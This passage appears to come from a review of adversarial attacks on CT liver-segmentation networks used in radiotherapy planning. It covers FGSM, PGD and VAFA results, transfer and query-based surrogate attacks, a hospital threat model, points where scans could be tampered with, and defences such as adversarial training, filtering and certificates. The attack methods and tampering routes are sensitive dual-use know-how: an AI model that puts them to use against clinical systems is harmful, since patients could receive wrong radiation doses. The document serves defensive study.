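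There appears to be no published liver score from a white-box test of a recent nnU-Net release or of TotalSegmentator, a free tool built on nnU-Net that outlines more than 100 structures on CT. These systems differ from most of the networks above in ways that could matter. For example, nnU-Net can average the outputs of several networks, so a single perturbation has to work on all of them. Averaging increases the computation needed for an attack but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker with full access can compute gradients through the whole average.

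Newer studies have moved to other tasks. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) attacked a network that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, using endoscopy images, skin photographs and heart images, but no CT. FGSM and PGD lowered the network's Dice score on all three types of image, and larger perturbation budgets lowered it further.

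*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, June 2026) reports attacks on a U-Net that assesses CT image quality. Hospitals can use such software instead of human readers to find the lowest X-ray dose that still gives usable images. The scans showed a plastic test object, called a phantom, containing faint cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. For each image, the network used a four-level scale to rate the confidence that a cylinder was present, and marked the cylinder's position. The researchers trained five networks on different parts of a 30,000-image dataset.

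FGSM changed the confidence level in up to about 75% of images at budgets between 0.002 and 0.05, a range that includes the usual 8/255 (0.031). Any change of level counted as a success, so a drop of one level from "certainly present" counted as much as missing the cylinder completely. FGSM was less effective against position, the closer of the two tasks to drawing an outline, and succeeded in about 25% of images with small budgets and 42% with moderate ones.

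The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change η that alters the answer, by minimising

‖η‖₂² + c · g(x + η)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is positive while the correct answer still scores highest and shrinks as its lead narrows, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack succeeded on 52% of images for confidence and 55% for position, with less visible changes than FGSM. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should eventually succeed on nearly every image, so the search probably stopped too early or had poor gradients to follow, and 52% may understate how vulnerable the network is.

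Balli and colleagues also measured 93 statistics of brightness and texture in 723 pairs of original and attacked images, using an FGSM budget of only 0.001. Overall brightness hardly changed. The clearest difference was in a measure of how asymmetrically the brightness values of neighbouring pixels pair up, which rose by about 35% when an attack on the confidence rating succeeded. This suggests a change in fine texture, whereas VAFA damaged organ masks through slow variations. The two findings are compatible because the networks had different tasks and the attacks tend to produce different kinds of change. They suggest that a check for only one kind of pattern, such as extra grain, would miss some attacks.

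## Attacks without access to the network, and who could carry them out

An attacker who can't get the weights of a commercial contouring product can still try perturbations made on another network, or run scans through the product and learn from the masks it returns. In tests on public CT scans, PGD perturbations made on one network barely affected a second network's segmentations, but VAFA perturbations made them much worse.

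### A threat model for a hospital

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. As an example, suppose a radiotherapy department sends each planning CT to a commercial product, which returns a liver mask for a planner to check.

An attacker would need a goal that a wrong liver mask serves. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, list many reasons for tampering with scans, including insurance fraud, sabotage of research, removing a political leader and murder. Most of these depend on a false diagnosis. Someone committing insurance fraud, for example, needs a radiologist to report an injury, and a wrong liver mask doesn't help with that. It would best serve an attacker who wants to injure a patient through the radiation dose or disrupt the department's work.

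The attacker probably knows the product's name, can guess that it resembles a U-Net, and can download public scans such as those in LiTS. The attacker does not know the weights, the training scans or the exact clipping range. If the department used TotalSegmentator instead, the attacker could download the weights and carry out a white-box attack.

Suppose the attacker can change each voxel of the stored scan by up to 13 HU before the product reads it, but can't change the product. A staff member might also be able to run scans through the product and see the masks. Malware in the image archive probably couldn't do this, so its author wouldn't know whether an attack had worked.

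Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to document the threat model they assumed and the robustness tests they ran, so that hospitals can plan around the results.

### Attacks by repeated queries

The most direct query attack estimates the slopes that FGSM uses. The attacker brightens one pixel slightly, runs the network again, records how much the loss changes, and repeats this for every pixel. A slice of 512 by 512 has 262,144 pixels, so at one minute per run, one estimate would take about six months. Later methods change many pixels at once and need far fewer runs. However, contouring products usually return a finished mask without probabilities. A tiny change to one pixel rarely alters that mask, so most of the estimated slopes would be zero.

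Copying the product is more practical. The attacker runs ordinary scans through it, trains a substitute network to reproduce the masks, and computes perturbations on the substitute, to which the attacker has full access. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes how Papernot and colleagues used this approach on online classifiers, relying only on the labels the classifiers returned. More than 84% of the resulting adversarial inputs fooled the original classifiers.

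A contouring product returns a mask that labels every voxel, so each query reveals much more than a query to a classifier would. A hundred ordinary scans might be enough to train a usable substitute, and the vendor would have little reason to suspect them. Training wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since Kim and colleagues needed only one graphics card. But nobody appears to have published such an attack on a commercial liver-contouring product, and a substitute that produces similar masks may not fail on the same perturbations.

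### Attacks by transfer

Malik and colleagues tested transfer by computing perturbations on each of their six networks and applying them to the other five. The table shows the results on the BTCV abdominal scans with the U-Net as the substitute. The first column of numbers is the mean Dice score over organs on unaltered scans, and the rest are drops from that score, all in points.

| Network tested | Unaltered | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
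|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net itself | 75.7 | 0.3 | 26.2 | 43.7 | 56.2 |
| SegResNet | 80.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 46.5 |
| UNETR | 72.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 27.0 |
| SwinUNETR | 78.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 36.6 |
| UMamba-B | 78.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 49.4 |
| UMamba-E | 77.1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 57.7 |

PGD lowered the U-Net's score by 43.7 points but SegResNet's by only 1.1, hardly more than random noise did. Malik and colleagues think that PGD's many steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute network. This would explain why FGSM, which takes one step, did less damage to the U-Net but slightly more to the other networks. Attacks may also transfer better between networks with similar designs. The largest PGD transfer on BTCV was from UMamba-B to its close relative UMamba-E, which lost 9.3 points.

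VAFA lowered SegResNet's score by 46.5 points, about four-fifths of the drop when the attack used SegResNet itself. These figures are averages over organs, so the liver mask could still have been nearly intact even though SegResNet's score fell to 34.4.

Averaging over every pair of networks shows that the result depends on the type of scan:

| Scans | PGD, same network | PGD, other networks | VAFA, same network | VAFA, other networks |
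|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT) | 41.3 | 3.0 | 56.2 | 40.8 |
| AbdomenCT-1K (abdominal CT) | 47.9 | 5.0 | 58.7 | 45.7 |
| ACDC (heart MRI) | 61.5 | 3.9 | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Hecktor (head and neck tumours) | 38.9 | 11.6 | 26.7 | 8.4 |

VAFA kept more than 70% of its effect on the organ scans but less than a third on the tumour scans, where PGD transferred better.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *SegTrans* that attacks on networks that segment photographs also often transfer poorly, partly because these networks depend on context in complicated ways. Their method raised the success rate by an average of 8.55% over the previous best.

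Classifiers seem much easier to fool by transfer. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which covers four medical image datasets, transferred attacks succeeded against transformer classifiers more than 91% of the time. Computing a perturbation on several substitute networks together made it almost as effective on unseen networks as on the substitutes. Malik and colleagues used one substitute at a time, so an attacker with several might do better than their PGD results suggest.

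On the other hand, the six networks were all trained on the same scans with the same preprocessing. An attacker wouldn't normally have the vendor's training data or know its clipping range, so the attack could be harder to transfer.

### Does VAFA find shared weaknesses or just degrade the scan?

Malik and colleagues suggest that changes to frequencies affect general patterns that many networks rely on, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that VAFA may remove detail that any network would need, because it coarsens the scan and doesn't limit the change to each voxel.

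Some of their results favour the simpler explanation. On the heart scans, the U-Net lost between 30.5 and 34.1 points to perturbations computed on the other networks, and 35.7 to those computed on the U-Net itself. On BTCV with a lower limit on coarseness (q_max = 20), perturbations computed on UNETR did more damage to four of the other five networks than those networks' own perturbations. UMamba-B, for example, lost about 15 points to UNETR's perturbations and about 10 to its own. If VAFA mainly exploited the weaknesses of one network, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps the attack on UNETR changed the scans more.

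On the tumour scans, by contrast, the U-Net lost 29.6 points to perturbations computed on the U-Net itself but only 4.8 to 9.2 to those computed on other networks, so most of the damage depended on which network was used to compute them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* also found almost no relationship between an attack's success and how much it degraded the image. Raising the perturbation budget 16-fold increased the success rate of transferred attacks on convolutional classifiers only from 75.5% to 79.0%. That study tested classifiers, though, and liver-segmentation networks may behave differently.

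The random noise in the transfer tests can't show whether VAFA's damage comes from degrading the scan or from the pattern of changes it chooses, because the noise is spread over all frequencies while VAFA's damage comes mostly from low-frequency waves. A better control would change each wave by the same amount as VAFA but choose at random whether to raise or lower it. If VAFA raises a wave's strength from 37 to 40, the control would set it to either 40 or 34. The changes would then have the same size at the same frequencies but would no longer be aimed at a network. Any damage that remained would be due to degradation, and the rest to VAFA's chosen pattern.

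Radiologists could also outline the liver on the scans altered by VAFA without seeing the originals. If their outlines still matched the expert's, the scans would contain enough information to find the liver, and the errors would be due to the networks.

If image degradation causes most of the segmentation error, an attacker does not need a substitute network and might succeed with a suitably chosen filter.

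### SAM-Med3D

SAM-Med3D is a general-purpose network for 3D medical images, trained on far more scans than the six networks above. On BTCV, it scored 73.2 on scans with PGD perturbations from the U-Net and 66.3 with VAFA perturbations from the same network. Malik and colleagues don't report its score on unaltered scans, but it was probably close to 73.2, because PGD hardly transferred to the other networks. If so, VAFA lowered SAM-Med3D's score by about 7 points, while the same perturbations lowered the other five networks' scores by between 27 and 58. The gap on AbdomenCT-1K was similar. SAM-Med3D did less well on the heart scans, where its score with VAFA from the U-Net was about 13 points below its PGD score.

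Malik and colleagues attribute SAM-Med3D's resistance to its large training set. But SAM-Med3D also relies on a user to mark the structure with one or more points, which could account for some of that resistance. If the points in these tests came from the expert's mask, as is common, SAM-Med3D was given each organ's location, while the other networks had to find it from the altered scan. To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers would need to train the same design on fewer scans and give it the same points.

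The result also provides little evidence about white-box attacks, since none of these perturbations were computed on SAM-Med3D. It suggests that a commercial product trained on a large and varied dataset could lose much less accuracy to a transferred attack than the networks trained on BTCV did, but one network is weak evidence for this.

### Where someone could alter a scan

A planning CT passes from the scanner to the computer that controls it, then over the hospital network to an image archive, the treatment planning system, or both. The contouring software may run on a hospital server or on the vendor's computers. Anyone who controls one of these computers, or an unprotected connection between them, could in principle replace the scan. Scans from other hospitals sometimes arrive on disc, and these could also be replaced.

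Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated the risk in a working hospital, with its permission. They connected a small device between a CT scanner and the network and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The hospital's encryption was ineffective, so the scan was readable in transit. The supplier of the hospital's archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting this traffic wasn't common practice.

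That was in 2019, and some hospitals have probably improved since, but archives remain a weak point. Asia Today's *군, 115만명 의료정보 담긴 시스템 뚫렸다…국방부 “재발방지 대책마련”* (2026) describes unauthorised access to the archives of six South Korean military hospitals, which held images of 1.15 million people. A network port had been open from November 2025 to March 2026, and a security audit did not find the problem until April. Yesil's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reports a recall of widely used archive software because of a security flaw. The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine have drawn up new cybersecurity guidelines. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) covers a meeting where four of the people who wrote the guidelines explained the threats to imaging departments.

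To carry out a perturbation attack, someone who can reach a scan must also compute a new perturbation for each patient, or find one that works on many patients, before contouring starts. The perturbation must still work after the product's resampling and clipping.

### Checks that would notice

A digital signature would detect even a perturbation of 1 HU. The scanner's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the scan and signs that hash with a secret key. Changing a single voxel gives a different hash, so the signature no longer matches. The check works equally well against an adversarial perturbation and a crude forgery.

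DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some suppliers offered this feature, but that they had never seen an archive use it. To protect a liver mask, the contouring product would have to check the signature on the copy of the scan it receives, because the radiologist's viewing software might check a different copy. Signatures also fail if an attacker who controls the scanner's computer changes the scan before it is signed.

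Encryption protects a scan in transit but not after someone breaks into the archive. Comparing the planning system's copy with the archive's would reveal a change made to only one. Forgery-detection software is less dependable. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that detects edited photographs from the camera's noise pattern, but the unmodified method didn't work on their altered CT scans because CT reconstruction changes the noise.

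### The record of real attacks

No real adversarial attack on a clinical segmentation system appears to have been documented. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn of misdiagnosis and insurance fraud but concede that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out such attacks in practice.

Few real attacks have been documented outside medicine either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious intent, and others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and couldn't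 identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for ransomware, where victims receive a ransom demand. Few hospitals could detect a faint change to a scan, and staff who saw a bad mask would probably redraw it without asking why it was bad.

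Still, the known intrusions show that criminals usually want data or ransom from hospitals, and none of the attacks described here required knowledge of a neural network. Vital Imaging's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that intruders took files from its network of imaging centres. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* describes a ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center that closed clinics and caused elective procedures to be cancelled. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) gives other examples, including a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which provides laboratory services to Britain's National Health Service.

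### Simpler ways to do harm

An intruder who can alter scans can often do worse things more easily. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers have to defeat a whole system, usually without access to the model, and needn't keep their changes invisible. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds that adversarial examples are only one of the methods available to attackers. In radiotherapy, the most obvious alternative is to change the liver outline. The planning system stores it separately from the scan, and an intruder who can edit that file can choose the exact shape without computing a perturbation. An edit made after a planner had approved the outline might also escape review.

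An attacker can also edit the anatomy. Mirsky and colleagues trained networks to add lung tumours to CT scans and remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed about 95% of the removed ones. Even after the radiologists were warned, the added tumours fooled them 60% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures) and the removals about 90% of the time. Simpler forgeries, made by automatically pasting in tumours cut from other scans, were easier to catch. A radiologist looking for fakes identified all ten, but also judged three genuine scans to be fake.

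An adversarial perturbation leaves less to notice in the scan than edited anatomy does, but the error still shows in the mask. The planner sees the wrong outline drawn over a liver that looks normal, so a large error should be obvious. A transferred attack makes this worse for the attacker, who can't see the product's output and so has little control over the shape of the error. The likely result is a strange mask that the planner redraws. If the attacker edits the anatomy instead, the scan and the mask can agree.

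A perturbation could help hide the attack after the harm is done, because investigators who opened the scan would see an ordinary liver with a bad outline and would probably blame the software. It could also suit someone who can change a scan before it reaches the hospital but has no access to the planning system, for example when another clinic supplies the scan. That attacker would still need a perturbation that transfers to the hospital's product, and the planner would have to miss the error.

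## Making segmentation networks harder to fool

A digital signature can reveal that someone has changed a scan, but it leaves the network as easy to fool as before. Engineers can also try to make the network robust, which means that its mask stays accurate under every change in a stated set. If S is that set, the robust Dice score for a scan x with expert mask y is

robust Dice = lowest value of Dice(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in S

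A network that withstands any change of up to 4/255 per voxel may fail at 8/255, or when someone warps the anatomy slightly.

Nobody can calculate this lowest score directly, because S contains too many changes to try. An attack gives only an upper limit on the score, while a mathematical proof, called a certificate, gives a lower limit. Most defences for medical segmentation have only the upper limit.

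### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked scans. Dong and colleagues write it as a minimum over the network's weights, θ, of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of the average over scans of [ max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of C(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The part in brackets is an attack on one training scan, usually by PGD. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the attacked scan. The expert's outline y stays the same, so the network learns to reproduce it despite the perturbation. Each training step changes the weights, so the software has to compute new perturbations against them.

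Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, tested adversarial training on a network that outlines the pancreas on CT. The attacks could change each voxel by at most 3% of a 340 HU range, or about 10 HU. After ordinary training, the network had a Dice score of 0.878 on unaltered scans, 0.427 under single-step FGSM and 0.020 under five smaller steps of the same attack. After adversarial training, the same three scores were 0.791, 0.676 and 0.660.

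The improvement under attack is large, but so is the loss of almost 9 points on unaltered scans. The standard deviation between patients also rose from 7 to 12 points, so scores for some patients probably fell much more than the average. Li and colleagues tested the network with the same five-step attack and settings they had used to train it, so a different attack might have pushed the score well below 0.660.

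#### Computing time and "free" training

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten-step attacks takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, timed nnU-Net training on heart MRI slices, where one round took 31 seconds without attacks and 476 seconds with them. At that ratio, the three to four days that Kim and colleagues needed to train their abdominal CT network would become six to nine weeks.

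Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training in 2019 to avoid most of this cost. A single backward pass can give the slopes for the weights and the slopes for the pixels, but ordinary adversarial training uses only one of the two sets each time. The free version uses both:

1. Run the network on the scan plus the current perturbation, and compute both sets of slopes.
2. Use the weight slopes to take one training step.
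3. Use the pixel slopes to take one attack step, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat with the same scan m times, then move to the next scan and keep the perturbation as a starting point.

If the engineer also divides the number of passes through the data by m, training takes about as much computation as ordinary training. But the weights change between attack steps, so each perturbation is a less thorough attack than PGD on a fixed network.

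#### Choosing a budget for each scan

A large training budget protects against large attacks but tends to lower the score on unaltered scans. Ma and Liang measured this with nnU-Net on MRI slices of the hippocampus. Their largest attack had a Euclidean size of 10, equivalent to changing every pixel by about a fifth of the image's standard deviation. The ordinary network scored 0.759 on unaltered slices and almost zero under that attack. Training with a budget of 1 gave scores of 0.751 on unaltered slices and 0.175 under attack, while a budget of 15 gave 0.711 and 0.483.

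They then gave each training image its own budget, which grows if the loss on the attacked image stays below the network's typical loss on unaltered images and shrinks if the loss is higher. The idea is that some images need less perturbation than others to make the network fail, and the network learns little from a perturbation that is far too strong for the image. This network scored 0.785 on unaltered hippocampus slices and 0.558 under the largest attack, both better than with ordinary training.

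The same method raised the score on unaltered heart slices from 0.795 to 0.915, but the test set had only three patients. The score was averaged over slices, so a slice showing a sliver of heart counted as much as a full cross-section. When Ma and Liang pooled all the voxels, the ordinary network already scored 0.92, so much of the improvement may have come from slices with little heart. The hippocampus result, from 35 test patients, is better evidence that robustness needn't reduce accuracy. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on liver CT.

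### Separating the training from the network design

Daza and colleagues used free adversarial training on their network ROG, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and five repeats of each image. Across the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, this training generally improved scores under attack, usually without a large loss on unaltered scans. Scores under attack improved most for large structures such as the liver and clearly defined ones such as the left atrium of the heart.

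One possible reason is that large organs have a smaller share of their voxels near an edge, where labels are easiest to flip. In a 1,500 ml sphere, about the volume of a liver, 4% of the tissue lies within 1 mm of the surface, compared with 11% in an 80 ml sphere, which is closer to the volume of a pancreas. Daza and colleagues did not test this explanation.

ROG averaged 0.69 on the Decathlon's unaltered test scans, compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net. On the liver task, which averages the scores for the whole liver and its tumours, ROG scored 0.75 and nnU-Net 0.84. These gaps can't show that making a network robust lowers its accuracy, because ROG is a single small network with 2.6 million parameters, the nnU-Net entry combined several networks, and Daza and colleagues do not state whether they submitted the ordinary or the adversarially trained version of ROG. A large part of the gap in the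 overall average came from lung tumours, on which ROG scored 0.36 and nnU-Net 0.69.

Under attack, ROG's liver masks stayed nearly intact while nnU-Net's broke into fragments, but the two systems differed in both design and training. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test ROG and nnU-Net, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. Daza and colleagues tested every combination except nnU-Net with adversarial training.

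The three they did test suggest that training mattered most. The ordinary version of ROG failed badly under AutoPGD, so its design gave little protection, but adversarial training made the same design more robust. Ma and Liang's MRI experiments fill part of the gap by showing that nnU-Net also becomes more robust with adversarial training.

### Attacks left out of training

Hanif and colleagues trained several copies of the UNETR network on abdominal CT, each against a different attack, and then tested every copy against all the attacks. The table gives Dice scores averaged over all 14 classes, not for the liver alone. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and VAFA had a coarseness limit of 20.

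| Trained against | Unaltered | PGD | FGSM | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.743 | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.322 |
| Random noise | 0.732 | 0.614 | 0.618 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 0.724 | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.390 |
| PGD | 0.735 | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.425 |
| VAFA | 0.747 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.663 |

Training against PGD raised the score under VAFA by about 10 points to 0.425, which is still far too low for clinical use. Training against VAFA doubled the original score under VAFA to 0.663, and helped against PGD almost as much as training against PGD did. Random noise gave no protection, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments.

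In tests by Malik and colleagues, PGD perturbations barely transferred between networks, while VAFA perturbations transferred well. A vendor that trained its network only against PGD would therefore be protecting it mainly from the attack that a hospital attacker without access to the network is least likely to use successfully.

Hanif and colleagues improved their defence further by adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and attacked scans. The term is the sum of the absolute differences between the cosine transforms of the two outputs. Adding it raised the score on unaltered scans from 0.747 to 0.757 and the score under PGD from 0.648 to 0.659, while the score under VAFA stayed at 0.663.

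The results for UNETR++, the second network in the study, are less encouraging. Training against PGD lowered its score on unaltered scans from 0.847 to 0.754, its score under PGD from 0.775 to 0.678, and its score under VAFA from 0.453 to 0.382. Training against VAFA with the extra loss term raised the score under VAFA to 0.782, but the score under PGD was 0.706, still lower than without any defence.

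FGSM lowered the undefended network's score more than PGD did, to 0.731, but the PGD-trained network scored only 0.678 under either attack. Adversarial training can therefore fail on one network even if it worked on another with the same scans and budget, so engineers need to check each network separately.

Hanif and colleagues also left some attacks untested when they trained against VAFA, including the warping attack of Chen and colleagues and the texture changes of Lee and colleagues. Engineers can train against more attacks, but each adds computing time, and an attacker can still look for one they left out.

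### Filtering the scan

Hospitals can't usually retrain a commercial product, but they or the vendor could filter each scan before the network processes it. If ψ is the filter, the network's output becomes f(ψ(x + δ)). The filter should remove the perturbation and leave the anatomy unchanged. Dong and colleagues warn that filtering is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because the informative part may occupy only a few pixels. This risk is smaller for a whole liver than for a small tumour inside it.

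In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested three filters on a U-Net using two attacks. Both attacks used only the mask the network returned and were limited to 500 queries per ultrasound clip. The first adds grainy noise, like the speckle in any ultrasound image, near the edge of the predicted nodule. The second transforms the image into waves and randomly shifts the middle frequencies. On 31 test images, the speckle attack lowered the average Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the frequency attack lowered it to 0.65.

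The simplest filter blurred the image slightly and then replaced each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 square around it. It raised the score under the speckle attack from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering 36% of the lost Dice on average. The other two filters ran the network on five randomly altered copies of the image and combined the results, which recovered 29% and 28%.

None of the filters gave a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon call this result inconclusive because, with 31 images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting improvements as small as those it measured. The filters may help slightly, but there is no good evidence that they do.

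They describe the harm to performance on unaltered images as negligible, since Dice changed by at most 0.003. Other measures changed more. With the blur and median filter, the network found 81% of the nodule instead of 76%, but the share of its mask that was truly nodule fell from 81% to 76%. HD95 rose from 33 to 41 pixels, though one unusual clip strongly affected that average. The filter seems to enlarge the masks even without an attack. This may explain part of its apparent success, because the attacks made the network miss nodule tissue.

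Simple calculations suggest that filters would also work unevenly on CT. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces independent pixel changes of ±13.3 HU to a typical size of about 3.8 HU. But it leaves more than 99% of a wave that repeats every 64 pixels, and VAFA did most of its damage through low-frequency waves. A filter strong enough to remove those would also remove much of the anatomy that the network uses to find the liver.

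Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, put a filter inside the network. A wavelet transform describes each 2 by 2 block of pixels with four numbers: its overall brightness and its left-right, top-bottom and diagonal differences. The network keeps the brightness, learns how much of the left-right and top-bottom differences to keep, and deletes the diagonal difference, which tends to contain a lot of noise. It then rebuilds the image and combines features from the rebuilt and original versions. During training, the software also adds small random noise inside the network's layers.

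The CT results are for lung nodules, and the liver results are for tumours on MRI. On lung CT under a PGD attack, an ordinary U-Net scored 0.376 and the new network scored 0.695. Adversarial training raised the ordinary U-Net's score to 0.763, higher than the new design achieved alone. Combining the two raised the score to 0.871.

That last figure, for the combined defence under attack, is suspiciously close to the 0.873 that the new network scored on unaltered scans without adversarial training. The defence may be that strong, but the attack may also have been weak, and Lu and colleagues do not state its budget. They also cropped each image closely around the nodule, which limits how much wrong tissue a mask can include.

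The wavelet filter seems to have contributed little. In a test on thyroid ultrasound under PGD, a basic network scored 0.406. Adding a block that combines information at several scales raised the score to 0.502, adding noise inside the layers then raised it to 0.628, and adding the wavelet filter raised it only to 0.654. One reason may be that the network receives the original image alongside the filtered one, so the detail the filter removes can still influence the mask.

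### Weak tests make defences look strong

A high score under attack can mean that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. Ma and Liang's undefended heart network scored 0.578 under a ten-step version of FGSM, but only 0.017 under 100-step PGD with the same perturbation budget of 15. The ten-step attack alone would have made the network look moderately robust.

An older example is defensive distillation, in which engineers train one network normally and then train a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the expert's yes-or-no labels. During this training, the software divides the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1, which is meant to make the second network respond more smoothly to changes in the image.

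Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation*, tested distillation on a 3D U-Net that outlines brain tumours on MRI. At a distillation temperature of 5,000, the distilled network did better under attack than the adversarially trained ones. But they acknowledge that they compared the defences mainly under one-step attacks. The ten-step attack they had already tried on the undefended network was stronger, reducing the Dice score for the tumour core by 58%, compared with 31% for a single step.

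Carlini and Wagner showed that distillation gave image classifiers almost no protection. It can stop FGSM, but it does so by making the slopes vanish. Suppose a network trained at temperature T = 100 gives a pixel a liver score 200 higher than its background score. During training, the software divides that lead by 100, which leaves 2 and a liver probability of 0.88. After training, the software no longer divides the lead, so the probability of background is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the slope zero and leaves FGSM with no direction to follow.

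However, the network is no harder to fool. An attacker who divides the scores by 100 before computing the slopes can again find a usable direction. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Liu and colleagues did not check for it, so we can't tell from their results whether distillation protected the network or only disabled the attack.

Filters need a similar test, called an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the filter and computes the perturbation through it. Dietrich and McShannon computed their perturbations on the unfiltered network, so their 36% is the recovery against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks might do better. A blur, like resampling, is easy for an attacker with full access to include in the calculation.

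Raising the perturbation budget also tests the attack itself. With a large enough budget, the attacker can replace the scan with anything, so the Dice score should fall close to zero. If it levels off well above that, the attack is failing. Ma and Liang ran this check on their undefended segmentation networks, raising the budget until the score was nearly zero. Repeating it on the defended network would show whether the attack still works against the defence.

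### Certificates

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change below a certain size can alter a label. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for classifiers in 2019. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the scan, runs the network, and repeats this many times with new noise. Each pixel gets the label it received most often.

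Suppose the network labels a given pixel "liver" with probability p, where p is above 0.5. The majority label can't change as long as the Euclidean size of the perturbation is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67.

The formula works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the scan, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖₂. The shift does the most harm if a flat boundary at right angles to it separates the noisy copies labelled "liver" from the rest. In that worst case, the probability of "liver" falls to

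Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

This reaches 0.5 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ equals R. The proof does not require knowing the network's weights or assuming anything about how the attacker chose δ.

The certified size is very small compared with CT attacks. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, R is 0.17. An attack that changes every pixel of a 512 by 512 slice by 8/255 has a Euclidean size of 512 × 8/255, or about 16, which is about 95 times as large. If the input range is 400 HU wide and the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certificate covers only 0.13 HU per pixel. It would also cover a change of 67 HU to a single pixel, but these attacks change many pixels at once.

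Running the network more often doesn't raise R enough. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same label, the usual statistical calculation would establish only that p is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. That gives R = 0.95, or 0.74 HU per pixel. More noise would increase R, but σ = 0.25 already means 100 HU of noise, about ten times as much as in a routine scan. To reach R = 16 with p = 0.75, σ would have to be about 24, or 24 times the whole input range, and no network could find a liver in an image that noisy.

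Computing time is also a problem. Li and colleagues' pancreas network took 111 seconds per scan on a graphics card of its time, so 100 noisy runs would have taken about three hours per scan.

For segmentation, the software has to certify every pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted the method in 2021 by letting it leave a pixel unlabelled when the votes are too close. Suppose a slice contains 26,000 liver pixels, the smoothed mask matches the expert's, and the software can't certify 750 pixels just inside the edge and 750 just outside. A perturbation within the certified size could flip at most those 1,500 pixels. If it flipped them all, the Dice score would be 2 × 25,250 / 52,000, or 0.97, so the software can guarantee a high score for the whole mask without certifying the pixels along its edge.

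Laousy and colleagues published the best-known certified results for medical segmentation in 2023, and describe them as the first such baseline. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before segmenting it. This cleaning allows more noise for the same accuracy, and they report high certified Dice scores on chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. No one appears to have published a certificate for a liver mask on CT. The arithmetic above suggests that one made by this method would cover changes of less than 1 HU per pixel, while the usual attacks change each pixel by 6 to 13 HU.

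## Whether failure under attack shows unreliability in ordinary use

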